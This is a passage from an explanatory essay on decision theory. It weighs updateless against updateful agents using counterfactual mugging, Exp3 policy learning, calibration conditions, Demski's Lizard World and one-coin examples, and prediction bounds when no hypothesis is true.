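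In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a general theorem about such learners. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy. The theorem covers learners that keep exploring every action, come to choose the action with the highest estimated reward almost always, and have accurate estimates in the limit. If the policy of such a learner converges, it converges to a ratifiable one.

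Their version of Newcomb's problem shows how this can reduce the learner's reward. Let p be the probability with which the agent takes one box. Taking one box earns 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while taking both earns 5 more in either case. The expected reward of the whole policy is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes has the higher expected reward, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. The learner ends up with 5 a round when it could have had 10. The theorem also covers counterfactual mugging, which Bell and colleagues do not discuss, because refusing to pay is the only ratifiable policy there.

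A learner that stops exploring can avoid this result by luck. If it pays from the start and never tries refusing, it never learns that refusing saves $100, so it keeps collecting prizes.

Scoring actions can still lead to the best policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find the agent. Choosing between Damascus and Aleppo at random is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Bell and colleagues simulated a variant in which dying in Aleppo is less bad, and found that learners reliably reached the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. An ordinary learner can also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees each separate choice, because the box is then full when the learner takes only that box and empty when it takes both. More accurate prediction doesn't help in the mugging,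 where the payment and the prize never occur in the same round.

Bell and colleagues give a practical example of the same difficulty. Suppose a self-driving car is randomly assigned each day to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it is doing, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving does better. Once everyone knows these cars are always careful, people cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

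The remedy is to score whole policies. Before the toss, the learner picks either "pay when asked" or "refuse", then scores that policy on all gains and losses in the round, including the prize if the coin lands heads. Over many rounds, paying when asked averages $4,950 per round, while refusing averages $0.

### Learning to pay with Exp3

Exp3 is a standard algorithm that can do this. Peter Auer and colleagues published it in 2002, and according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) its name stands for exponential exploration and exploitation. They designed it for bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) writes the algorithm with policies as the options:

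1. Give every policy the same probability.
2. Draw a policy π with its current probability p(π), follow it for one round, and record the loss ℓ on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Estimate the loss of π as ℓ/p(π), and the loss of every other policy as 0.
4. Multiply each policy's probability by exp(−η × its estimated loss), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm receives the loss of π in only a fraction p(π) of rounds, so step 3 divides by p(π) to make the estimate right on average: p(π) × ℓ/p(π) + (1 − p(π)) × 0 = ℓ. The number η controls how fast the probabilities change. For K options and a known number of rounds n, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) sets η to √(2 ln K / nK).

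In the mugging, let a loss of 0 stand for winning $10,000 and a loss of 1 for giving up $100. Refusing always has a loss of about 0.99, while paying has an average loss of 0.5. Exp3 therefore shifts its probability towards paying.

The guarantee limits regret, measured here against the best single policy on the list. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of √(7TK ln K) on the expected regret over T rounds, which is about 3.1√T with two policies. In dollars per round, this means the learner's average falls short of the best policy's by at most about $31,500/√T, which is $315 after 10,000 rounds and about $31 after a million. For the first forty rounds the bound is larger than $4,950, so it is uninformative.

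The payoffs must have known limits, because the bound in dollars is proportional to the difference between the best and worst payoffs. The argument also depends on Omega responding to the policy that Exp3 drew for this round. If Omega instead responds to the probabilities from which Exp3 draws, the chance of a prize is the same whichever policy is drawn, so drawing "pay" makes no difference on heads and costs $100 on tails. Exp3 would then learn to refuse, just as the learner that scores actions does.

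### When the predictor has a memory

Something similar happens if Omega reacts one round late, awarding each prize according to the agent's policy in the previous round. Within a round, the agent's current policy then affects only the payment, so Exp3 again learns to refuse. Its regret stays low under the usual definition, which compares the learner's results with what another policy would have earned in each round if Omega had still reacted to the learner's actual policies. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison loses most of its meaning when the opponent adapts. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner with one that had followed the alternative policy from the beginning, so that the opponent would have reacted to that policy too. In this example, the policy regret of always refusing is about $4,950 a round.

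They also supply a repair, which is to hold each policy for a block of τ rounds and give the learning algorithm only the average loss of the block. If the opponent remembers at most m rounds and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret bound for J rounds. The middle term allows for the start of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous policy. For Exp3, R grows as the square root of the number of rounds, and a block length proportional to the cube root of T gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). This is worse than √T, but the average shortfall still shrinks to zero. When Omega is a single day behind, blocks of two days are enough. Paying then earns $2,500 more in prizes per day than refusing, on average, and costs $50.

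No method works against an opponent with an unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that looks only at the player's first move and, if it was a particular one, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. An Omega that withheld all prizes after a single refusal would be such an opponent, because a learner that has to refuse once to find out what refusing does could never recover. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this kind of situation a trap. In one of its examples, going left at the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell, while a second environment reverses the directions. An agent that gives the second environment a probability of 0.6 should go right, and it gets no chance to correct itself if its guess was bad. The 0.6 could still be a frequency if many agents had faced the same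 choice and someone had kept count, but the agent can't learn it from its own trials.

Kosoy accepts that an algorithm based on Exp3 can learn to do well in repeated problems with predictors, but says that this misses the point, because the algorithm amounts to blind trial and error over policies, whereas a good learner should exploit regularities in the world. With 1,024 policies to choose from, the bound requires 5,120 times as many rounds as with two to guarantee the same average shortfall. Exp3 also treats the policies as unrelated, so learning to pay an Omega who asks on a Monday doesn't teach it whether to pay one who asks on a Tuesday. Exp3 therefore shows that a learner can learn to behave as the updateless rule recommends, but it is a poor model of how an intelligent agent would learn to do so.

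### Beliefs that match the problem

Most decision problems in the literature involve no learning. Whoever writes the problem stipulates what the agent believes. Demski requires these beliefs to match how the problem actually runs. He calls this requirement calibration, and it is a simple substitute for an account of how the agent learned its beliefs. He defines two versions, which differ in how they treat a problem's calls to the agent's decision procedure.

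Under observation calibration, each call comes with an observation o. The beliefs supplied to the procedure must equal P(world | o), where P gives the true probabilities of the worlds when this procedure is in use. This requirement doesn't apply when o has probability zero. In the mugging, o is "the coin landed tails", so the procedure receives the belief that tails is certain. When the coin lands heads, Omega calls the procedure with the same belief to find out what it would do. The belief is false in that world but still calibrated, because it only has to be correct given o. An updateful procedure refuses to pay and an updateless one pays, so observation calibration favours the updateless rule if we judge procedures by their average results.

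Subjective-state calibration is stricter about what a predictor may imagine. It covers all the calls in which the procedure receives a given set of beliefs, including calls that Omega makes only to predict it. The beliefs must match how often each kind of world occurs among those calls. Certainty of tails fails this test, because half of the calls are in worlds where the coin landed heads. To pass, the problem would have to give the agent a belief such as "I seem to see tails, but there is an even chance that the coin landed heads and that Omega is only imagining me". An updateful agent with this belief values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so it pays. This condition favours the updateful rule, because it ensures that the agent's current beliefs contain the information it needs to choose well.

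Counting calls is awkward because calls that affect nobody's payoff can still change the calibrated probability. Suppose that whenever the coin lands tails, Omega imagines the agent 999 more times and ignores the results. If every call counts equally, the calibrated probability of heads drops from 1/2 to 1/1,001, while observation calibration is unaffected. Demski dislikes building a counting rule into the definition. He also considers observation calibration more general, since one can redescribe practically any problem that meets the call-counting condition so that it meets observation calibration, while the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do. But he can imagine coming to think that the two conditions are equally expressive. Part of the dispute about updating would then be about how to describe what the agent knows when Omega asks for the money.

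Calibration is an idealisation in either form. Agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and learning by Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that they become calibrated. Demski would drop the calibration requirement only if he could replace it with a theory of what a learner can come to know.

### A mugging that happens once

Chris Leong, who has written about counterfactual mugging on LessWrong, insists that Nesov's original version is the one that needs justifying. In that version, Omega asks only once and the agent has made no commitment to pay.

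Demski replied to Leong that no agent appears from nowhere, faces one decision and vanishes. If one did, it would have learned nothing, and any behaviour would be as reasonable as any other. The agent in Nesov's story has somehow become confident that the coin was fair and that Omega is honest and can predict its behaviour. To evaluate the agent's choice, we need a plausible account of how it learned these things.

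Even if the agent has never faced a mugging, it could check other statements that Omega has made, watch Omega predict other people and examine records of the coin. Leong agrees, and adds that an agent could also rely on trustworthy testimony. The link between being willing to pay and receiving the prize is harder to observe, because nobody sees the same person face both outcomes of one toss. But if a thousand copies of a computer program that pays are each mugged once, each with its own coin, about 500 will win $10,000 and about 500 will lose $100. If q is 0.005, about five will win and the thousand together will lose around $49,500. These figures are frequencies, even though each copy meets Omega only once.

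Evidence of this kind can also justify refusing. Suppose frauds tell Omega's story and ask for $100, but never award a prize. With a fair coin, there is on average one $10,000 prize for each honest request, so a policy of paying gains $9,900 per honest request and loses $100 per fraudulent one. The policy is worth adopting only if more than one request in a hundred is honest. Nobody has yet met an honest Omega, so a person who hears this story from a stranger should refuse to pay.

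Frequencies can determine what the prior should be, but not whether an agent should keep using it after the coin lands. Leong objects that citing the average of $4,950 assumes that the other branch still matters. Demski answers that people think about decision theory in advance, to guide future choices, when both sides of the coin are still possible. Leong considers this close to proof by definition, and he has a point, since an agent can also start thinking about the problem after the coin lands.

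Leong prefers to base the case on a different problem, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which he and another LessWrong user, Cousin_it, devised independently. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. Omega then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays either way is certain to gain $9,900, while one that treats its behaviour on the other side as irrelevant refuses either way and gets nothing. The comparison doesn't depend on the prior, because the agent that pays does better whichever way the coin lands. So even someone who cares only about the actual world has a reason to be the kind of agent that pays. In the original mugging, an agent that has already seen tails has no such reason, since paying leaves it $100 poorer in the only world it cares about.

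## Can an agent that never updates still learn?

A designer who has records of Omega's past tosses can use them to set an agent's prior. But nobody has records of everything, so the agent will have to learn much for itself. An agent that always decides by its original probabilities can learn in many situations but not all, and it sometimes fails even when the truth is among its hypotheses.

### Responding to evidence without updating

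An updateless agent can respond to what it sees, as the urn problem showed. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, sometimes wrote as if such an agent were scared of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that, for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would want it to react in that branch, so the agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything. Soto agreed, and called the scared agent a caricature for lay readers.

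In an example from cousin_it, one of two envelopes contains $100, and opening the other costs $10,000. A long calculation would show which is which. Under an even prior, opening one at random is worth −$4,950 on average, leaving both shut is worth nothing, and calculating before opening one is worth $100. The best policy is therefore to calculate if there is time and to leave the envelopes shut if there isn't. Given time to calculate, an agent with this policy opens the right envelope without ever updating its prior.

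Soto still worries that the prior also determines in advance how much the agent's actions will depend on evidence. This dependence helps the agent respond well in some situations but makes it exploitable in others. No single rule for when to allow it works for every prior, so a bad prior may favour a policy of ignoring evidence against that prior.

### One coin, reused forever

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a mugging in which the agent has all the information it could want. Omega's coin lands tails and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega returns, asks for another $100 for the same toss, and says it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted what the agent would do in each week of the tails branch and paid it $10,000 for every week in which it would have given up $100.

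Under the prior, each week of paying is still worth $4,950. These values add up, so paying every week beats paying only some weeks. Demski discounts later money to keep the totals finite. At a discount of 1% a week, paying forever is worth $1,000,000 if the coin lands heads and costs $10,000 if it lands tails, so the policy is worth $495,000 before the toss. The updateless agent therefore never stops paying. After ten years it has paid $52,000 for the sake of the heads branch, though it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

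We can treat "heads forever" and "tails forever" as two possible environments. A learning guarantee would require the agent's average regret to shrink towards zero in both. Suppose the agent pays in a fraction x of the weeks in the tails branch. Its regret is then 100x dollars a week on tails and 10,000(1 − x) dollars a week on heads, and no value of x makes both zero. An updateful agent also fails this requirement, because it chooses x = 0, which is ideal on tails but forfeits every prize on heads.

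Exp3, the algorithm that learned to pay when Omega tossed a fresh coin each day, does no better. In the tails branch, paying loses $100 every week, so the algorithm soon stops paying. In the heads branch, Omega bases each prize on what the algorithm would have done after those losses, so the prizes stop too.

Demski expects readers to grow uneasy over the weeks and, by the hundredth payment, to feel they are wasting money on an imaginary world. Some people who replied to him did not feel this way. One compared the game to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski later conceded that the example persuades only those who already share his intuition.

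The sceptics have a good case here. A designer responsible for a thousand agents, each playing this game with its own coin, would want them all to keep paying. The prior is therefore working as intended, even though about half of the agents lose money for the rest of their lives.

### Lizard World

This defence doesn't apply to Demski's second example. People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega assume, usually without saying so, that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the decision.

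Suppose the prior gives some weight to Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory, including in what it prescribes on Earth. The policy need not agree when it comes to the lizards' own offer, which is a counterfactual mugging. The agent lives on Earth and can see that it does.

Let w_L and w_E be the prior weights of Lizard World and Earth, R the lizards' reward, and G the expected gain from being an agent that pays Omega on Earth. The updateless agent refuses to pay Omega when

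w_L · R > w_E · G.

If Earth holds a single mugging, G is $4,950. With no other worlds in the prior, the reward needed is:

| Prior weight of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1/1,000 | about $5 million |
| 1/1,000,000 | about $5 billion |

If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, any positive weight can matter, however small. The lizards could reward anything, including being the kind of agent that would burn a tenth of its income on Earth, and an updateless agent with the wrong prior would burn it. An updateful agent that can see it is on Earth gives Lizard World a probability of zero and keeps its money.

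More experience can make a single decision easier to sway. Suppose the agent first watches ten tosses of an unrelated fair coin, and Omega considers only what the agent would do after the record it actually saw. There are 1,024 equally likely records, so paying after any one of them contributes $4,950/1,024, or about $4.83, to the value of paying on Earth. If the two worlds have equal weight, lizards who care only about what the agent does after that one record can secure a refusal for $5. They would still have to spend $4,950 in all to secure refusals after every record, but an agent that acts on a long and detailed history always decides after one particular record.

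Agents need broad priors to learn, because they can't become confident in a hypothesis they gave no weight. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favours those that a short program can express. Demski argues that a prior this broad will contain many strange worlds with strange incentives, and that an updateless agent can't learn to disregard them.

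One commenter asked whether every Bayesian agent has this problem. An updateful agent might also start out believing that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Demski replied that an updateful agent can deal with the god in ways that don't work on the lizards. The god hypothesis is about the agent's own world, so evidence can count against it. If it gives each day's events half the probability that a rival hypothesis gives them, twenty days reduce its weight relative to the rival by a factor of about a million. This also helps an updateless agent, because the god would reward it in a branch that contains those same twenty days, and that branch is correspondingly improbable. The lizards give their reward in a branch where the agent never sees Earth, so nothing it sees on Earth makes that reward count for less.

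Designers can also train an updateful agent by telling it when its expectations are wrong, but such feedback does not change the prior weight of Lizard World. Favouring simple hypotheses may not reduce that weight much, because lizards who reward behaviour in a great many worlds need not single out Earth and so may have a short description. If utility has an upper limit, spreading the reward over many worlds makes less of it depend on Earth, unless the lizards give no reward at all without good behaviour in every world.

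Another commenter pointed out that the prior may also contain worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward. If these have total weight w_A and impose a penalty as large as the reward, the condition for refusing becomes

(w_L − w_A) · R > w_E · G.

If Lizard World has a weight of one in a million and its opposite has a weight 1% lower, the reward must exceed about $495 billion instead of $5 billion. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he doubts that everything cancels. He now expects that, unless someone designed the prior with this problem in mind, an updateless agent with a broad prior will often respond more to remote possibilities than to what it knows about its own branch. How often this happens depends on the prior, and nobody has calculated it for a realistic one.

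### Values that reach into other branches

A similar failure can arise if the agent is uncertain about what it should value. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a superintelligent machine whose designers know that people ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. The machine will learn which one within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Filling it with the one people don't value is worth nothing.

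The outcome depends on whether each possible set of values is concerned only with the world in which it is the true one. Demski uses the name "nosy neighbors" for values that also count what the machine would have made in the other world. The expected values under the prior are:

| Policy | Values count one world | Values count both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
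| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, an updateless machine learns what people value and provides it. In the second, it makes rainbows regardless of what it learns, because puppies are slightly harder to produce. Nosy values are less unusual than they sound, because someone who cares what happens in a simulation or an abstract mathematical structure already cares about something that can describe another world in detail.

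A commenter thought that always making rainbows was right in the second case, because if satisfying a given set of values is worth as much in one world as in the other, there is no point in finding out which world this is. Demski replied that this is correct if the even odds describe what people want. But if they describe uncertainty about what people want, and people actually want puppies, the machine causes an avoidable catastrophe. They disagree over whether to maximise expected value by one's own estimate or to look for a policy that does acceptably well by the true values, whatever they are. Demski prefers the second, and his essay proposes choosing the policy through bargaining between the hypotheses.

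### Two conditions for learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also tries to state what it would take for an updateless agent to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on the agent's first n observations.

- Learning-UDT: for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent follows the updateless rule with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

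Learning-UDT requires the agent's later decisions to be the best ones by its original prior and by every updated version of that prior. Because they are best by the original prior, the agent eventually behaves exactly as an updateless agent would. The condition restricts which priors the agent can have, since the same decisions must eventually be best under the original prior and all its updated versions.

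Eventual Learning requires the agent to take every observation into account sooner or later, but allows a delay. If f(t) = t, there is no delay and the agent is fully updateful. Demski has a slower f in mind, because he wants an agent that meets a fresh coin each time to learn to pay. According to Demski, an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning and follows the ordinary updateless rule satisfies Learning-UDT.

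The two repeated muggings show how the conditions differ. Suppose the schedule is f(t) = t/100, rounded down, and the agent makes one observation a week, beginning with the first toss.

| Agent | A fresh coin every week | One coin, which landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | Always pays | Always pays |
| Updateful | Never pays | Never pays |
| Eventual Learning, f(t) = t/100 | Always pays | Pays for 99 weeks, then stops |
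| Learning-UDT | Pays, at least from some week on | No behaviour qualifies |

With fresh coins, an agent on this schedule has not yet taken account of the current toss when Omega asks for money, so it always pays. With one coin, it takes account of the toss in week 100 and refuses from then on, which limits its loss to $9,900. Judged before the toss, however, it gives up $4,950 for each week it refuses. It would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it never stopped paying, which is the kind of dynamic inconsistency that updateless decision theory was meant to prevent.

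Learning-UDT fails differently in the one-coin game. Paying every week is best under P₀, but refusing every week is best under P₁, so no sequence of decisions can satisfy both. An agent can meet the condition only if its prior gives the game too little weight to affect its choices, or gives heads a probability below 1/101, in which case it refuses from the start.

People who say that UDT solves a decision problem assume that the agent could have learned it was facing that problem. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that this assumption may be false, though he doesn't insist that a rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning. He leaves open whether anyone can construct a prior that is rich enough to learn about counterfactual muggings and under which the ordinary updateless rule satisfies Learning-UDT.

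### The comparison with traps

Learning theorists already know of another unavoidable obstacle, traps from which an agent can never recover. If any unfamiliar action might be a trap, the agent has to rely on its prior to decide which ones to risk, and it will never find out what some of the others would have done. Kosoy considers the conflict between updatelessness and learning similar. In her view, learning means eventually moving to something like updated probabilities, and an agent can't do that while remaining dependent on another branch forever. She would have the agent keep its prior about physics but learn about logic.

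The two obstacles differ in what the agent knows. An agent worried about traps lacks information that it can't safely get. In the one-coin game, the agent has the information from the first week, but its prior favours a policy that doesn't use it.

Theorists usually deal with traps by assuming that there are none. They don't believe this of the real world, where a person can fall off a cliff, but they can't prove that a learner will do well without some such assumption. Demski suggests similarly assuming that cross-branch dependence is bounded. He doesn't define this exactly, but in the simplest version, what the agent does after some date would have no effect on any other branch.

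If Omega stopped after 500 weeks, for example, the updateless agent would lose $50,000 on tails. That averages $5 a week over 10,000 weeks, and the average loss shrinks towards zero as the agent's life gets longer. Learning-UDT also becomes possible, because P₀ and P₁ no longer differ about anything after week 500. Lizards who judged only an agent's first 500 weeks would likewise lose their influence over it.

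Demski also wonders whether the bound might hold automatically for agents with limited computing power. The agent pays only because it believes that its choice is linked to Omega's prediction in the other branch, and a limited agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. But this limit doesn't seem to be enough to guarantee the bound, because a single belief, such as "Omega will use the same coin every week", can link infinitely many choices.

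### Is a reason in the prior a good reason?

A strict defender of updatelessness will see no problem to solve, a view Demski presents through an imagined opponent in a dialogue. The opponent argues that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its own branch only when its prior gives it a good reason, such as a prize in another branch. Any rule that makes the agent learn in Demski's sense will eventually make it ignore that reason. An agent that does so by updating will want to rewrite itself. The agent could instead adopt a prior that limits dependence between branches, but advising this means advising delusion unless someone can explain why reality has the same limit.

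Demski concedes that reality rules out neither the one-coin game nor Lizard World. He also replied that no theorem showed an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself, but he and his colleagues have since supplied some. His main answer, which doesn't depend on those theorems, is that "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'." In the counterfactual mugging, the coin is stipulated to be fair, so the prior's reason for paying is guaranteed to be good. Nobody has given a similar guarantee for everything in a broad prior.

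The defender replies that an agent has no better guide than its own prior, because if the agent rates every possible set of beliefs by how useful they would be in later decisions, it will expect its own to be the most useful. Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice may think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers without knowing what they are, and she may think the same of her own future probabilities.

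In that case, says the defender, Alice can treat Bob's probabilities as evidence. She adopts the rule

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

so that on learning that Bob gives X a probability of y, she gives it y as well. Her original prior already contains this rule and never has to change. But to plan for everything Bob might believe, she has to represent all his possible states of belief within her own. If his beliefs are as extensive as hers, they may not fit. The defender can still describe updating as a shortcut for agents with limited computing power. Demski resists this, because it leaves the perfect updateless agent as the ideal that everyone else approximates.

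Demski asks the defender which prior to give a machine that already knows exactly what people value. The defender chooses humanity's own prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of them would be disastrous according to the correct one. The defender agrees that the machine should find out which candidate is correct and use it. Demski says people are in the same position as the machine, since they too are still working out which prior they endorse.

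One commenter asked why this kind of updating should be safer than the others. Something in the world could punish an agent for changing its mind about which prior it endorses, just as Omega penalises an agent for taking account of the coin. Demski is willing to assume that this doesn't happen in order to get clean results, provided that the resulting theory behaves reasonably when the assumption fails. He also hopes for a compromise in which the agent accepts repeated offers only some of the time. The commenter replied that such an agent is still updateless in some decisions and updateful in others, and that every decision forces a choice between the two. This is true, but an agent that pays for 99 weeks and then stops limits its loss on tails while still collecting $990,000 on heads.

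Demski's position needs a standard for priors other than accuracy. Once the coin has landed tails, certainty of tails is more accurate than even odds, so accuracy can't justify going back to even odds. He is inclined to call a coin fair if its toss belongs naturally to a sequence in which about half the tosses land heads and he can find no pattern to exploit. By this standard, even odds may still be right for the coin that Omega keeps reusing, even after a thousand weeks, while Lizard World belongs to no sequence that anyone has sampled. An agent that applied the standard could keep paying Omega and ignore the lizards, provided it could think of the better prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* starts from agents that have never thought of some of the possibilities that matter.

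## What goes wrong when none of the hypotheses is true?

The agent that worries about Lizard World at least has Earth among its hypotheses, whereas no hypothesis that most real agents could hold describes their world exactly. In this non-realizable setting, a prior can still guide predictions, but its probabilities no longer give the chance that any hypothesis is true, which is a problem for an agent that plans to rely on them permanently.

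### Why the truth is usually missing

An agent is part of its world, so an exact model of that world would have to include the agent and the model itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that such a model couldn't fit in the agent's head. Even with unlimited room, an exact model may be impossible because the world can react to it. If builders will look at the finished map of a road and then build the road somewhere else, no map can be correct, however large it is.

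An agent's hypotheses can also all be false when its environment contains other agents. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategy the other player is using. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. For example, the class might consist of all fixed, repeating patterns of moves in rock-paper-scissors. A player who learns to beat any such pattern adapts to the opponent, so that player isn't following a fixed pattern. When two of these players meet, each faces an opponent outside its hypotheses. Nobody has yet found a natural and general class that avoids this problem.

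Making the agent more powerful doesn't help if its neighbours are equally powerful. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, considers roughly every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so an environment containing a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) favours a remedy based on reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device, and answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

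Kosoy and Pathak also list predictors among the things that make realizability fail. This is awkward for updatelessness, since most of the arguments for it involve predictors. An agent can hold a rough hypothesis such as "Omega rewards people who would pay", which may be all it needs. But it can't fully simulate an Omega that is simulating it, so its prior won't contain a complete description of any world in which the two meet.

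If exactly one hypothesis is true, a weight of 1% on a hypothesis can mean that it has a 1% chance of being the true one. If the agent knows that all the hypotheses are false, the weight must mean something else. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) raises this objection to statisticians who regard a prior as a statement of belief, because they often use priors that express beliefs they know to be false. The paper still defends Bayesian methods, which have often succeeded with models that are obviously wrong.

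### What survives: a bound on prediction error

Part of the explanation for that success is a guarantee that never mentions truth. Treat each hypothesis h as a forecaster with prior weight w_h, and let h(e) be the probability it gives to the whole sequence of observations e. The agent's own probability for the sequence is the weighted average

M(e) = Σ w_h · h(e), summed over the hypotheses.

Log loss measures how badly a forecaster did. If the forecaster gave probability p to what happened, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 1. The probability of a sequence is the product of the successive forecasts, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss over the sequence e is log₂(1/h(e)) for the hypothesis and log₂(1/M(e)) for the agent.

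A sum of terms that are never negative is at least as large as any one of them, so M(e) ≥ w_h · h(e). Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

log₂(1/M(e)) ≤ log₂(1/h(e)) + log₂(1/w_h).

The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the base-2 logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. For a weight of one in a thousand the excess is at most 10 bits, and for one in a million at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million observations, 20 bits averages 0.00002 bits per observation. An updateless agent scored for accuracy makes the same forecasts, so the same bound applies to it.

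The guarantee compares the agent only with its own hypotheses. In the earlier example, a coin alternates between heads and tails, and the learner divides its confidence equally between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one time in three and that it does so two times in three. After 100 tosses the learner has lost about 108.5 bits, exactly as much as each hypothesis. Someone who gave heads a probability of one half every time would have lost 100 bits, and someone who spotted the pattern would have lost almost none. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) says that when the model is false, updating tends towards the best approximations available and can alternate forever between several that are equally good. *Embedded Agency* warns that even while the bound holds, the agent's probabilities may be miscalibrated and its estimates of averages and causes may be wrong.

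Wyeth and Hutter found that a mixture can have low total loss without learning what an agent's actions do. They used a very broad mixture to predict an agent's actions and observations in an environment where each observation copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The bound still holds because it covers actions and observations together, so good predictions of the actions can make up for bad predictions of the observations. But this failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether their agent would ever choose them itself. A standard correction to the mixture's probabilities also lets it learn any deterministic environment that a computer can simulate.

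The guarantees for choosing actions are much weaker. The existing results showing that AIXI acts well all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Even then, a small prior weight on the true environment can allow large regret. Under the regret bound given earlier, a weight of one in a million multiplies the possible regret by a million, whereas it adds only 20 bits to the log loss.

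The log-loss bound applies only to forecasts of the history that actually occurs, so it does not protect trades between branches. An agent that pays Omega is paying for a prize in a branch it will never observe, and no later observation can be used to score the weight it gave that branch.

### A weight that never moves

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a coin. The first, that it lands heads two times in three, has a prior weight of 1%. The second, that it lands heads one time in three, has a prior weight of 99%. Each head is twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis. After seven heads in a row, the odds have gone from 1:99 to 128:99, and an agent that updates gives the first hypothesis a probability of 56%.

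Omega now offers a contract. If the coin favours heads, signing costs $100. If it favours tails, signing costs nothing, and Omega works out what would have happened if the coin had favoured heads, including how the tosses would have landed. Omega pays the agent $10 if the agent would have signed in that case.

Let r be the record of tosses the agent has seen, and P(r | heads) the chance of that record from a coin that favours heads. Under the prior, a policy of signing after r adds

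P(r | heads) · (0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $100) = P(r | heads) · $8.90.

The record affects the cost and the prize equally, because Omega's imagined tosses produce r exactly as often as a heads-favouring coin would. The updateless agent therefore signs whatever the record is. In this trade it always gives "favours heads" a weight of 1%, even though it uses the tosses in the normal way to forecast the next one.

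Compare an agent that accepts the logic of the bargain but values both sides of it by its current probabilities:

| Heads seen, with no tails | Current probability of "favours heads" | Value of the bargain by current probabilities | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | +$8.90 | +$8.90 |
| 3 | 7.5% | +$1.78 | +$8.90 |
| 4 | 13.9% | −$5.30 | +$8.90 |
| 7 | 56.4% | −$52.03 | +$8.90 |
| 20 | 99.99% | −$99.99 | +$8.90 |

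If the 1% is a frequency, a designer should use the last column. Out of 100 agents with 100 coins, the unlucky one that has seen twenty heads would lose $100, but the same policy would win $10 for each of the 99 others, for a total gain of $890.

But suppose the coin has heads on both sides, so neither hypothesis is true. Every toss lands heads, which favours the first hypothesis two to one. Updating at least moves the agent to the better approximation, a forecast of nearly two thirds for heads. The updateless agent makes the same forecast but signs anyway and loses $100. If all the coins are like this one, every agent that signs loses $100 and none collects $10, so the 99% did not correspond to any actual proportion.

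*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes a wrong model as somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate. In a trade between branches, the prior's influence doesn't shrink, so an updateless agent with a wrong model is also still affected by errors in its prior.

### How far back should the prior go?

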